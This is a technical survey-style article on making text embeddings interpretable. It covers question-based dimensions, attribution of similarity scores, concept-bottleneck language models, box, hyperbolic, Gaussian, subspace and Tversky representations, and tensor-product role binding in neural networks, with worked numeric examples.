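These papers measure readability by "cognitive load", the number of "yes" answers two texts share, calculated as the dot product of their yes-or-no vectors. This favours short lists over clear ones. Word counts have a load of 6, which is lower and therefore better than any of the question lists, even though word counts can't represent a paraphrase. For LDIR, Wang and colleagues get a load of 14 by setting the highest values to 1 and the rest to 0, but this lowers the similarity score from 82.8 to 75.9. With the full vectors, the dot product adds up 500 fractions, and they accept that the measure doesn't suit this case. None of these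 counts measures whether a person understands the comparison better.

### Do the dimensions match their labels?

A dimension's value may be wrong even when the question that labels it is clear. The small classifiers that Sun and colleagues trained matched 96% of GPT-4o-mini's answers, but about 88% of those answers were "no", so a classifier that always answered "no" would have matched about 88%. When the trained classifiers answered "yes", GPT-4o-mini had also answered "yes" in only 74% of cases.

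They also turned about 4% of GPT-4o-mini's "no" answers into "yes". If that rate held everywhere, a vector of 9,614 answers would contain more than 300 false "yes" answers. The true number may be lower, because the test favoured texts close to each question's own cluster, where mistakes are easier to make. Still, readers look mainly at the "yes" answers, which are less reliable than the "no" answers.

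The language model that supplies the answers also makes mistakes. Benara and colleagues tested several models on 54 classification datasets and found fairly high average accuracy. But on the question "Is the input about math research?", accuracy was close to chance. The other texts in that dataset came from fields such as chemistry, and the models answered "yes" to most of them because they also contained numbers and notation.

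Good results on a task can hide such errors. Benara and colleagues also trained a single small model to answer all 674 questions, and it matched the original answers only 88.5% of the time. Predictions of brain activity based on its answers were almost as good, with an average correlation of 0.111 instead of 0.114, because each prediction combines many answers. This doesn't help anyone who relies on one particular answer.

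S3BERT's labels have a different problem. Opitz and Frank count two sentences as agreeing completely about named entities if neither mentions a person or place. A high score for that aspect can therefore mean that the sentences mention the same people or places, or that they mention none.

The best test of a label is to remove its dimension and check what changes. Anand and colleagues removed one sense at a time and measured the remaining distance between texts in a given style and texts in the opposite style. Removing the sense linked to misspellings and missing capitals reduced this distance by 66% for those styles and slightly increased it, on average, for the others. Removing the sense linked to determiners and certainty reduced the distance by only 7% for the styles it was linked to. The first label is well supported, but the second describes little of what separates those styles in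 the embedding.

### Dividing an ordinary score among words

Another option is to keep the ordinary embedding and explain each similarity score afterwards. This is easy if a model simply averages fixed word vectors. Suppose "dog" is (1, 0), "barks" is (0, 1), "hound" is (0.8, 0.6) and "howls" is (0, 1). The dot product of the averages for "dog barks" and "hound howls" is 0.6, which splits into four parts:

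| | hound | howls |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.20 | 0 |
| barks | 0.15 | 0.25 |

In a transformer, every word can affect how the others are processed, so the split takes more work. The method of integrated Jacobians starts from an uninformative input r and moves to the real text x in small steps. At each step it measures how the embedding responds to small changes in each word's vector, and it averages these responses into a matrix J. If r has an embedding of zero, the text's embedding equals J(x − r), and the dot product of two texts is

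e₁·e₂ = (x₁ − r)ᵀ J₁ᵀ J₂ (x₂ − r)

Multiplying this out and grouping the terms by word gives a table like the one above.

An ordinary model usually needs some fine-tuning before the parts add up exactly; without it the split is approximate. The method also takes two backward passes through the network per embedding dimension, or 2,048 for a 1,024-number vector. Opitz and colleagues point out that the method traces the score back to the words themselves. Matching several vectors per text, by contrast, compares vectors that already mix in information from neighbouring words.

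The values in a table can add up to the correct total without correctly explaining it, because many tables have the same sum. A different uninformative input can also lead to a different table. Nor does the table show why a pair of words matters. It might assign a negative value to the pair "two" and "three", but a person has to infer that the sentences differ in number. With question-based embeddings, by contrast, the scores follow exactly from the listed answers, but some of those answers are false, and the scores belong to a different and usually weaker embedding.

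Opitz and colleagues therefore recommend treating each method as a separate piece of evidence. Several studies, including one that used attribution, suggest that similarity models give too little weight to negation. Another study tested search models on ranking documents that differed only by a negation, and most of the models did no better than random ordering.

### Language models with a layer of named concepts

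Readable dimensions would be more informative inside a language model, where they could affect its output. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. These models first predict human-readable concepts and then base their answers on them. The original models were classifiers. In some later versions for text, a language model proposes the concepts, much as GPT-4 proposed questions for embeddings.

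In an additive version, the activation is a sum of concept vectors, each multiplied by the concept's strength. Leaving normalisation aside, the score of each next token is then a sum of one term per concept. Suppose "law" has a strength of 2 and "sport" a strength of 0.5, and their vectors have dot products of 1.5 and −0.4 with the unembedding vector for "court". The score for "court" is 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 2.8. Setting the strength of "law" to 0 lowers the score to −0.2. This effect follows from the design, whereas a concept found with a probe has to be tested to see whether it affects the output.

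The largest example is Steerling, a language model described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). It uses an additive bottleneck with more than 100,000 concepts, and its developers are aiming for millions. Earlier models that were interpretable by design, including the "Backpack" models that iBERT builds on, were substantially smaller and had far fewer concepts. A language model needs many concepts because it has to predict every kind of text, and a short list would leave out much of what that requires.

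Restricting a model to named concepts tends to reduce its accuracy, so some designs let other information through as well. The concepts then explain less of the output. Even with a strict bottleneck, a name can be misleading. For example, next-token training could teach a model to raise the value of "law" for any formal text, because this makes formal words more likely. The effect of "law" on the output would still be easy to calculate, but the name would be too narrow. Checking the name requires near misses, such as formal letters that have nothing to do with law, just as it does for the labels of sparse autoencoders.

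*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) adds concept dimensions at selected layers of a transformer and passes summaries of them to the part of the model that makes the prediction. Training determines what the dimensions represent, so nobody has to list the concepts in advance. However, the dimensions have no names, and a person has to work out what each one responds to.

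## What can replace points and distances?

Naming the coordinates of an embedding doesn't change what a distance can express. Two lists of yes-or-no answers still have the same cosine in either order, so the score can't show that "dog" implies "animal" but not the reverse. Researchers have therefore tried replacing the point with a richer object, or the distance with a different comparison. Each alternative adds a relation that a plain distance lacks:

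| Alternative | What stands for "dog" | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Box | A rectangular region | Whether one concept includes another |
| Hyperbolic embedding | A point in a curved space | Level in a hierarchy |
| Gaussian embedding | A probability distribution | How broad or uncertain a meaning is |
| Subspace | A line, a plane or a larger flat space | "And", "or" and "not" |
| Contrast model | A set of features | What two items share and what only one has |
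| Conceptual space | A region on named dimensions | In which respect two items are alike |

### Boxes and inclusion

A box has a lower and an upper limit in every dimension instead of a single value. Suppose "dog" is a box 2 wide and 1 high, and it lies inside a box for "animal" that is 4 wide and 3 high. Their overlap has an area of 2. Chheda, Goyal and colleagues (2021), in *Box Embeddings*, divide the overlap by the area of one box to measure inclusion:

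share of "dog" inside "animal" = 2/2 = 1

share of "animal" inside "dog" = 2/12 = 1/6

Concepts can be represented as boxes whose areas stand for probabilities. If the "dog" box lies inside the "animal" box and fills a sixth of it, then every dog is an animal, and one animal in six is a dog. The overlap of two boxes is also a box, so it can represent what belongs to both concepts. For example, the overlap of "herb" and "fruit" should contain "banana".

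Order embeddings, which Ivan Vendrov and colleagues introduced in 2016, are a simpler version with only lower limits. "Dog" at (3, 2) lies inside "animal" at (1, 1) because both of its limits are higher. But without upper limits, any two regions overlap, whereas boxes can be completely separate. For example, "dog" at (3, 2) and "cat" at (1, 5) share everything beyond (3, 5), although nothing is both a dog and a cat.

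But boxes are hard to train. Training adjusts them according to how small changes affect the loss. If the boxes for "dog" and "animal" start far apart, their overlap is 0 and stays 0 after any small move, so the loss doesn't indicate which way to move them. *Improving Local Identifiability in Probabilistic Box Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the same problem occurs when one box lies entirely inside another and the two should be separate, because moving the inner box slightly doesn't change the overlap.

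Soft boxes avoid such dead ends by never letting the overlap reach exactly 0. Let x be the length of the overlap in one dimension, with a negative value for a gap. An early version replaces max(0, x) with

T · log(1 + e^(x/T))

With T = 1, a gap of 1 gives 0.31 and a gap of 0.5 gives 0.47, so moving the boxes closer together now changes the loss. This mainly helps boxes that are apart. Dasgupta and colleagues treat the position of every edge as a random variable with a Gumbel distribution, then estimate the average overlap. All the edges of both boxes then affect the result, even when one box surrounds the other.

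They tested this on the 82,114 nouns of WordNet. The models learned direct links, such as dog–canine, and had to predict implied ones, such as dog–animal. Gumbel boxes had an F1 score of 51.2, against 45.4 for the earlier soft boxes, 43.0 for order embeddings and 28.9 for a hyperbolic embedding. A penalty on very large boxes raised the score to 62.6. But extra data helped much more than better geometry. When Chheda and colleagues added half of the implied links to the training data of a similar model, its score rose from 59.4 to 94.2.

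Opitz and colleagues warn that volumes shrink towards zero in high dimensions because each is a product of many numbers. Working with logarithms prevents rounding errors, but inclusion is still a strict test. If 95% of the "dog" box lies within the limits of the "animal" box in each of 128 dimensions, only 0.14% of its volume lies inside the "animal" box.

### Boxes for whole prompts

*PROMPT2BOX* (Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) extends boxes from single words to prompts for language models. The box for "write an adventure story" should lie inside the box for "write a story", since every valid answer to the first prompt is also valid for the second. The method adds two small networks to an ordinary sentence encoder, one for the centre of the box and one for its width, which increases the number of parameters by about 2%.

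The main obstacle is a shortage of examples in which one prompt implies another. Bhuiya and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite real prompts in increasingly general terms, producing 20,000 chains of 4 to 10 prompts. They then tested whether a model could start from one prompt and find a more constrained version of it. Boxes succeeded 73.8% of the time, a hyperbolic embedding 65.9% and ordinary vectors 64.0%. Without any entailment data, boxes still beat vectors, 68.7% to 62.7%, so the geometry itself seems to help.

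The volume of a box also measured how specific a prompt was, although the boxes weren't trained for this. Language models tend to get lower scores on more specific prompts. Box volume predicted this decline with 45% less error than prompt length did on one dataset, and 18% less on another.

Negation is awkward for boxes because the region outside a box is not itself a box. *BoxLitE* (2026) redefines the complement so that it is always a box. In one dimension, the complement of a box from L to U runs from −s − L to s − U, for a fixed s. If one box lies inside another, the complement of the inner box contains the complement of the outer one, as it should. But a box can overlap its own complement. With s = 5, the complement of the box from 1 to 3 runs from −6 to 2. A simpler solution is to subtract areas. In the example above, "animal but not dog" has an area of 12 − 2 = 10. This gives the right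 probability, but the remaining region is not a box.

### Hyperbolic space and hierarchies

A tree in which every node has three branches has 59,049 nodes at its tenth level. On an ordinary plane, a circle with a radius of 10 has a circumference of about 63, so placing the nodes around it would put about 940 of them in each unit of length. In a hyperbolic plane, the circumference grows exponentially with the radius and is about 69,000 at a radius of 10, which leaves more than one unit per node.

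Distances in hyperbolic space also behave as they do in a tree, where the path between two leaves runs through their common ancestor. If two points are each 5 from the centre of a hyperbolic plane and 90 degrees apart, the distance between them is 9.3, nearly as long as the route through the centre, which is 10. On an ordinary plane the distance would be 7.1.

One common formula gives every point an extra coordinate, x₀ = √(1 + x₁² + … + x_d²), and defines distance as

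d(x, y) = arcosh(x₀y₀ − x₁y₁ − … − x_d y_d)

Hyperbolic distance is symmetric, like ordinary distance, so it can't show which of two words is more general. A word's level in the hierarchy has to come from its radius, the distance from the centre, with "animal" closer to the centre than "dog". However, a loss based only on distances between points doesn't determine where the centre is. The whole arrangement can slide across the space, which changes the radii but not those distances. Something else in the design or the training therefore has to link radius to generality.

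*HypRAG* (Madhu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) compared a hyperbolic text encoder with an ordinary one of the same size, 149 million parameters. In the hyperbolic model, the average radius rose from 2.90 for the broadest concepts to 3.49 for the most specific. The ordinary model's vectors did not get longer in this way. The paper also used a medical taxonomy to test whether each model could find an abstract at the right level among others on broader, neighbouring or unrelated subjects. The hyperbolic model succeeded 96.3% of the time and the ordinary one 81.0%.

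On a general embedding benchmark the gap was smaller, 56.4 against 54.1, and even that depended on how the model combined its token vectors. The hyperbolic model scored only 47.1 with a plain average, which lies too close to the centre and so makes a document look more general than it is. The better method gives more weight to tokens far from the centre.

Searching hyperbolic embeddings doesn't have to be slow. The document x nearest to a query y is the one with the smallest x₀y₀ − x₁y₁ − …, so reversing the sign of x₀ in every document turns the search into an ordinary search for the largest dot product. *Real-Time Hybrid Retrieval in Hyperbolic Space for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Edge Devices* (2026) describes hyperbolic retrieval on edge devices.

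Language models are a harder case. The survey *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025) describes hybrids that convert vectors between ordinary and hyperbolic space, and existing models with hyperbolic fine-tuning. In *HELM* (2025), He, Anand and colleagues trained fully hyperbolic language models with up to a billion parameters. The largest averaged 24.9% on five multiple-choice tests, compared with 23.9% for an ordinary model trained on the same 5 billion tokens. Random guessing would get about 24%, so these results provide almost no evidence about which geometry is better for a language model.

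### Probability distributions and breadth

Luke Vilnis and Andrew McCallum proposed in 2015 to represent each word by a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve in many dimensions. Its centre plays the part of the usual vector, and its spread can represent how general the word is. The usual comparison is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one distribution stands in for another. In one dimension it is

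KL(p, q) = ln(σ_q/σ_p) + [σ_p² + (μ_p − μ_q)²]/(2σ_q²) − ½

where μ is the centre and σ the spread. Suppose "dog" has a spread of 1, "animal" has a spread of 3, and their centres are 1 apart. The divergence is 0.71 from "dog" to "animal" and 3.40 from "animal" to "dog". The lower number shows that "dog" fits within "animal" much better than the reverse. But the divergence is 0 only for identical distributions, so inclusion has no fixed value as it does with boxes, and someone has to choose a cut-off.

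The spread can also mean several things. "Animal" is broad because it covers many species, while "bank" is ambiguous because it has unrelated meanings. A single Gaussian has only one peak, so it represents both words with a wide spread. Opitz and colleagues describe a third use, in which researchers randomly drop words from a sentence or switch off parts of the encoder and measure how much the embedding varies. This spread shows how stable the embedding is, not how general the sentence is. Readers therefore need to know how the developers produced the spread to interpret it.

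Storing a separate spread for each dimension doubles the size of an embedding, while storing how all d dimensions vary together takes up to d² numbers. *TaxoBell* (2026) combines Gaussians with boxes to add new terms to existing taxonomies.

### Subspaces and negation

*Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (Moreira, Marinho and colleagues, 2026) represents each concept as a subspace, which is a flat space through the origin, such as a line or a plane. Broader concepts get subspaces with more dimensions. A projection matrix P describes each subspace. It leaves vectors inside the subspace unchanged and removes the part of any other vector that is perpendicular to the subspace.

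Take three perpendicular axes for "dog", "parrot" and "kite". "Animal" is the plane of the first two, and "can fly" is the plane of the last two. Each matrix then has only ones and zeros on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

| Concept | Matrix | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | A | (1, 1, 0) |
| Can fly | F | (0, 1, 1) |
| Cannot fly | I − F | (1, 0, 0) |
| Animal and can fly | AF | (0, 1, 0) |
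| Animal or can fly | A + F − AF | (1, 1, 1) |
| Animal and cannot fly | A(I − F) | (1, 0, 0) |

The last row is the "dog" axis, as it should be. To measure how far concept i lies inside concept j, Moreira and colleagues calculate

Tr(PᵢPⱼ) / Tr(Pᵢ)

where Tr adds up the diagonal. This gives 1 for "dog" in "animal" and ½ for "animal" in "dog".

The rules for "and" and "or" are exact only if the order of multiplication doesn't matter, which is the case in this example. Subspaces also don't follow everyday logic. "Dog or parrot" is the whole plane containing the two axes, including the vector (1, 1, 0), which is in neither "dog" nor "parrot". That vector isn't in "not dog" either.

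A subspace has a whole number of dimensions, so training can't change that number gradually. Moreira and colleagues replace the projection's weight of 1 for each direction in the subspace with σ²/(σ² + λ), where σ is the direction's strength. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 2 gives a weight of 0.95 and a strength of 0.1 gives 0.05, so a subspace can gradually gain or lose a direction. The sum of the weights is a soft count of dimensions. In their examples, this sum rises from "A red car drives down the street" to "A vehicle is on the road" to "A vehicle".

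Subspaces did well on hierarchies. When training included a tenth of the implied links between WordNet's nouns, they had an F1 score of 94.3, and the next-best method had 89.4. With half of the links, another method scored slightly higher, 97.0 to 95.5. The comparison favors subspaces, because they used 16,384 trainable numbers per noun and the other methods used 10-dimensional embeddings. The correlation with human ratings of how far one noun is a kind of another was 0.68 for subspaces, 0.59 for Gaussians, 0.51 for hyperbolic embeddings and 0.39 for ordinary vectors.

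The negation test used 150 descriptions of scenes, such as two children on a picnic blanket eating sandwiches. Each came with two true statements and one false one, which Moreira and colleagues combined with "and" or "and not". The score is the chance that a true combination ranks above a false one, so guessing gets 50%:

| Representation | "And" | "And not" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vectors | 83–91% | 49–69% |
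| Boxes | 90–92% | not tested |
| Subspaces | 95–97% | 90–96% |

This win is less decisive than it looks. The test gave every method the separate statements and the logical operation, so the encoder never had to process the word "not" in a sentence, which is where embeddings used for search usually fail. The vectors also had to represent "not" by subtraction, which has no logical justification. A fairer baseline would score the two statements separately and multiply the first probability by one minus the second. The test could also have included boxes, by subtracting volumes.

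On ordinary pairs of sentences, the advantage almost disappears. Subspaces distinguished entailment from everything else with 91.9% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for boxes. A small classifier that received the two sentences' ordinary vectors and the difference between them also got 91.7%.

A 128-dimensional subspace takes 16,384 numbers, four times as many as a 4,096-number embedding, although Moreira and colleagues could compress theirs up to fourfold with little loss. Ordinary search software works with subspaces because Tr(PᵢPⱼ) is the dot product of the two matrices written out as long lists. Moreira and colleagues report searches nearly eight times as fast as with hyperbolic embeddings, but they gave only the subspaces a fast index and compared the query with every hyperbolic embedding. The sign reversal in HypRAG makes that full comparison unnecessary.

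### Shared and distinct features

Tversky didn't just criticise distance as a model of human similarity. His contrast model treats each item as a set of features:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

A ∩ B is the set of features that both items have, A − B is the set that only a has, and f measures how prominent a set is. Suppose North Korea and China share three features, and North Korea has one more that China lacks, while China has four more that North Korea lacks. If f counts features, θ is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 2.1, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 3 − 2 − 0.1 = 0.9. The model therefore reproduces the asymmetry in people's judgements, and a reader can see which features cause it.

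Sets change in jumps, so a network can't learn them directly by gradient descent. Doumbouya and colleagues instead have the network learn a list of feature vectors. An item has a feature if its dot product with the feature's vector is positive, and a larger dot product means a stronger feature. The network adds up the strengths of the shared and distinct features, then combines these sums into a similarity score using the weights θ, α and β, which it also learns. A Tversky layer uses this score where an ordinary layer would compare its input with stored vectors by dot product.

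They tried such layers in GPT-2 on a small collection of news text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better:

| GPT-2 version | Ordinary | Tversky |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, separate output vectors | 134.1 | 117.6 |
| From scratch, output vectors shared with the input | 136.0 | 125.9 |
| Pretrained, separate output vectors | 34.9 | 32.3 |
| Pretrained, output vectors shared with the input | 20.0 | 20.5 |

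The second Tversky model also had 35% fewer parameters. But the best model in the table is the ordinary pretrained GPT-2 with shared vectors, as OpenAI released it, partly because the Tversky features had to start from random values. On photographs of birds, a Tversky layer raised accuracy from 36.0% to 44.9% when the rest of the network was frozen. When the whole network could learn, the difference was only 0.1 percentage points.

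The evidence for interpretability comes from handwritten digits. Doumbouya and colleagues trained the features as small images and found recognisable strokes, such as the bar that some people draw through a 7. The images stored in an ordinary layer looked more like random texture. Nobody has shown that the thousands of features in the GPT-2 versions are as easy to recognise. Someone would still have to label them from examples, as with the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

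*Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (Albayrakoglu, 2026) applies set operations to whole documents. Suppose you want to know which of two ethical theories influenced a law more. Both theories share words like "harm" and "fairness" with the law, so both look similar to it. The method deletes the words that the two theories have in common from all three texts, then compares what is left of each theory with what is left of the law. Every step is readable because the features are words, but synonyms count as different features. So far, Albayrakoglu has demonstrated the method only on invented data.

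The paper also proves that similarities between pairs of documents don't determine how much three documents have in common. For example, any two of the sets {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d} share exactly one element, and so do any two of the sets {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. But the first three sets all contain a, while no element belongs to all three sets in the second group.

### Conceptual spaces

In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors kept distance but measured it between items' positions on "quality dimensions" such as hue, brightness, weight or temperature. Dimensions that belong together form a domain, such as colour. A natural concept is a convex region, so anything between two examples of the concept is also an example. If two shades are both red, so is every shade between them.

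This would explain Tversky's example of Jamaica, Cuba and Russia without giving up the triangle inequality. Here are some invented positions:

| | Location | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | 0 | 0 |
| Cuba | 1 | 9 |
| Russia | 10 | 10 |

Jamaica and Cuba are 1 apart in location, and Cuba and Russia are 1 apart in politics. Jamaica and Russia are 10 apart in both domains, and the triangle inequality holds within each. A comparison can also give more weight to whichever domain matters in the context.

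Conceptual spaces are the only alternative here whose contents are readable by definition, because people name the dimensions before placing anything on them. Having to name the dimensions first also makes these spaces hard to scale. Colour has well-studied dimensions, but those of "justice" or "mortgage" are much less clear. The closest working systems for text are embeddings with questions as coordinates and S3BERT's named groups of numbers, and both also require choosing a good list of questions or groups.

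### Does a richer relation make the contents readable?

Boxes, hyperbolic embeddings, Gaussians and subspaces can each give a person one readable number per item, which is its volume, radius, spread or number of dimensions, respectively. A person can tell from these numbers that "animal" is broader than "dog", but not that either is related to living things.

The coordinates don't show this either. As with ordinary vectors, rotating everything together doesn't change the scores for subspaces, hyperbolic embeddings or Tversky layers, so their axes are arbitrary. Boxes are different because their sides must be parallel to the axes, so rotating a box usually makes it invalid. The axes of a box model are therefore not arbitrary, but training doesn't label them. Stretching an axis leaves every inclusion score unchanged, so the width of a box on that axis has no fixed meaning.

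Most of these systems also start from an ordinary vector. Bhuiya and colleagues' encoder derives the box from a normal sentence embedding, so the embedding must already contain the information about which prompt is more general. The classifier that matched boxes and subspaces on entailment is more direct evidence of this, because it used ordinary vectors without comparing them by distance. A box or a subspace is a convenient way to use this information in a search engine that has to respect levels of generality. But probing the original embedding takes less work if the goal is to learn what the vector contains, and a probe can test for any property that has labelled examples.

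## Can sentence structure be encoded in vectors and recovered?

Adding word vectors together loses the role each word plays in a sentence. If "dog" is (1, 0) and "man" is (0, 1), their sum is (1, 1) whether the dog bites the man or the man bites the dog. Adding a vector for "bites" doesn't help, because it is the same in both sentences.

Addition does better on compound words. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of combining the vectors of a compound's parts, and addition did almost as well as the best of them. But addition would still give "houseboat" and "boathouse" the same vector.

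A transformer takes word order into account, so its vectors for the two sentences about the dog and the man do differ. Reading who bit whom from such a vector requires knowing how the transformer encodes roles in it.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In 1988, when neural networks were becoming popular as models of the mind, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that these networks couldn't explain a basic fact about thought. Any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They called this systematicity. Someone who had memorised a phrase book could know one sentence without the other, so real speakers must build both from the same parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts also have parts, as literally as the sentence contains the word "John".

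They also explained why it isn't enough to add features that combine a word with its grammatical role, such as "John-subject" and "Mary-object". "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would activate six features: John-subject, loves, Mary-object, Bill-subject, hates and Sally-object. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" would activate the same six. More specific features, such as "subject of a loving of Mary", would distinguish the two sentences, but the network would then need about as many features as the language has sentences.

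Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could imitate an ordinary symbol-processing computer. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma: a network either can't explain systematicity and so fails as a theory of the mind, or explains it by implementing symbols and so is no alternative to a symbolic theory.

### Smolensky's reply: tensor products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, answered with a rule for building structure into a vector. Words are "fillers", the positions they can occupy are "roles", and both have vectors. The tensor product of a filler and a role, written ⊗, multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, which gives a matrix. The sentence is the sum of these matrices. With agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1), and leaving out the verb:

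| Sentence | Sum | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog bites man | dog ⊗ agent + man ⊗ patient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Man bites dog | man ⊗ agent + dog ⊗ patient | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Multiplying a sentence's matrix by the agent vector, a step called unbinding, returns the vector for whoever acted. For "dog bites man", the first row gives 1·1 + 0·0 = 1 and the second gives 0·1 + 1·0 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), the vector for "dog". For "man bites dog", the result is (0, 1), the vector for "man".

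Roles can share columns. If "patient" is (1, 1) instead, the matrix for "dog bites man" has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −1) still gives (1, 0), the vector for "dog", because (1, −1) has a dot product of 1 with "agent" and 0 with "patient". Every role has such an unbinding vector as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

The scheme also avoids needing a separate feature for every pair of word and role. With 10,000 words and 10 roles, it needs 10,010 vectors instead of 100,000. Roles can themselves be combinations, such as "patient of the first clause", which distinguishes the person John loves from the person Bill hates.

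Tensor products can also place two sentences close together while preserving the structure of each. If the word vectors are orthogonal and all vectors have length 1, the cosine between "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" (again without the verb) equals the cosine between the two roles. If the roles have a cosine of 0.9, so do the sentences, yet unbinding recovers the agent of each sentence exactly.

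Philosophers disagreed about whether this met the challenge. In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that the network doesn't contain the parts of the sentence. The written sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "John", but the network holds only a sum, and they argued that parts that exist only in an analysis of the sum can't cause anything. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether the replies, including Smolensky's, had succeeded. Smolensky didn't want networks merely to implement symbols, because he expected such systems to be as brittle as earlier symbolic programs.

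### Fixed size at the price of noise

Tensor products grow quickly. If each word vector has 1,000 numbers and each role vector has 10, their tensor product is a matrix of 10,000 numbers. In "Mary thinks the dog bit the man", the clause "the dog bit the man" fills a role in the outer clause, which multiplies the size by 10 again.

Vector symbolic architectures are a family of methods that bind fillers to roles, usually without making the vectors longer. Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from 1991, use circular convolution:

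(a ⊛ b)ₖ = Σⱼ aⱼ bₖ₋ⱼ

The positions wrap around, so in a vector of three numbers position −1 is the last one. Convolving two vectors is equivalent to summing the entries of their tensor product along wrapped diagonals. For a = (1, 2, 0) and b = (0, 1, 3), this reduces the tensor product's nine entries to three, (6, 1, 5).

To recover a filler, the method convolves the sentence's vector with a copy of the role vector in which the numbers after the first are in reverse order. This returns the filler plus noise, so a program compares it with all known words and picks the closest. If the vectors are random, with 1,000 numbers and a length of about 1, and the sentence contains two pairs, the right word has a dot product of about 1 with the noisy filler, while wrong words typically score about 0.05 above or below zero. With 100 pairs in the same vector, wrong words typically score about 0.3 away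 from zero, and in a vocabulary of 50,000 a few dozen of them would score higher than the right one.

Pentti Kanerva's binary spatter codes use lists of zeros and ones and bind them with XOR, an operation that gives 1 wherever two lists differ. Binding 1011 to the role 0110 gives 1101, and applying the role again returns exactly 1011. Noise appears only when several pairs share one list, because a majority vote then decides each digit. Ross Gayler's multiply-add-permute method works similarly, but multiplies coordinates and can reorder them to mark positions.

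### Letting grammar combine the vectors

Bob Coecke, Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh and Stephen Clark proposed another approach in 2010. In their model the grammatical type of a word determines what kind of object represents it. A noun is a vector. An adjective turns one noun meaning into another, so it is a matrix. A transitive verb needs a subject and an object to make a sentence, so it is a three-dimensional block of numbers, V, and the sentence vector is

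sentenceₖ = Σᵢⱼ subjectᵢ Vᵢₖⱼ objectⱼ

People call this approach categorical because it uses category theory, a branch of mathematics, to match the steps of a grammatical analysis to operations on tensors.

For a small example, let the sentence vector be a single number that measures how plausible an event is. "Bites" is then a matrix:

| Who bites | Dog bitten | Man bitten |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.2 | 0.9 |
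| Man | 0.1 | 0.1 |

This method gives "dog bites man" a value of 0.9 and "man bites dog" a value of 0.1. Every step of the calculation is known, but nobody can work out from 0.9 which words were in the sentence. Tensor products store the parts of a sentence, whereas this method calculates a result from them. How much of the original sentence the result preserves depends on the verb's numbers and the size of the sentence vector.

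The main obstacle is how many numbers each verb needs. If every noun and sentence is represented by 300 numbers, a transitive verb needs 300³, or 27 million, and a verb like "give", which takes a subject and two objects, needs 8.1 billion. Few verbs appear in text often enough for a model to learn that many numbers, so researchers have used simplified versions, such as representing a verb as a 300 × 300 matrix. The method also needs a correct grammatical analysis of each sentence, while a language model works directly from the text.

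### Do language models use roles and fillers?

A network might learn a role–filler scheme without anyone having designed one into it. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a team that includes Smolensky, tested this in three steps:

1. Decide which fillers and roles each input contains.
2. Learn vectors for them, along with a matrix W and a constant b, so that W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b is as close as possible to the network's own vector.
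3. Put the calculated vector in place of the real one and check whether the network still gives the right answer.

The first tests used small networks trained to reverse lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the calculated vectors gave the right output at least 99.98% of the time in all ten runs. When all letters had the same role, the method failed. But that simpler scheme worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, which don't need the original order, so the method doesn't find structure everywhere.

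The largest test used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, Python code and English grammar. McCoy and colleagues replaced the input's vectors in every layer with calculated ones, except for wording that was the same in every prompt. The model's accuracy on each task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal.

They also edited single parts of the sum. To move "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" in its old role and added the one for its new role. GPT-OSS then usually responded as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving adjectives this way worked 98% of the time, and 31 kinds of edit worked 90% of the time on average. This is a good answer to Fodor and McLaughlin, because changing one part of the sum changes the output as expected.

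Fodor and Pylyshyn's other objection was that a network might have a separate, unrelated feature for every pair. McCoy and colleagues tested this by leaving some pairs out when they fitted the equation, so that "C", for example, never appeared in third place. If pairs were unrelated features, the equation could not calculate the missing ones. For an example with n missing pairs, it could at best guess which of the n leftover letters went in which of the n empty places, with a 1 in n! chance of being right (1 in 6 for three pairs). The equation did much better than this for nearly all the networks and tasks, though not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

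But systematic vectors don't guarantee systematic behaviour. In earlier work by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks trained on sentences that used "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may give vectors a regular structure only for combinations that appear in the training data.

The experiments have other limits. The researchers wrote a program to assign the roles for GPT-OSS, such as "adjective of the object" or "second letter in list x", so the equation describes how the model stores roles but not how it computes them. They also point out that a richer set of roles than the model uses would still fit its vectors. A good fit also doesn't show which of the common vector symbolic methods a model resembles, because they are all special cases of the equation, in which the matrix W can do the compressing.

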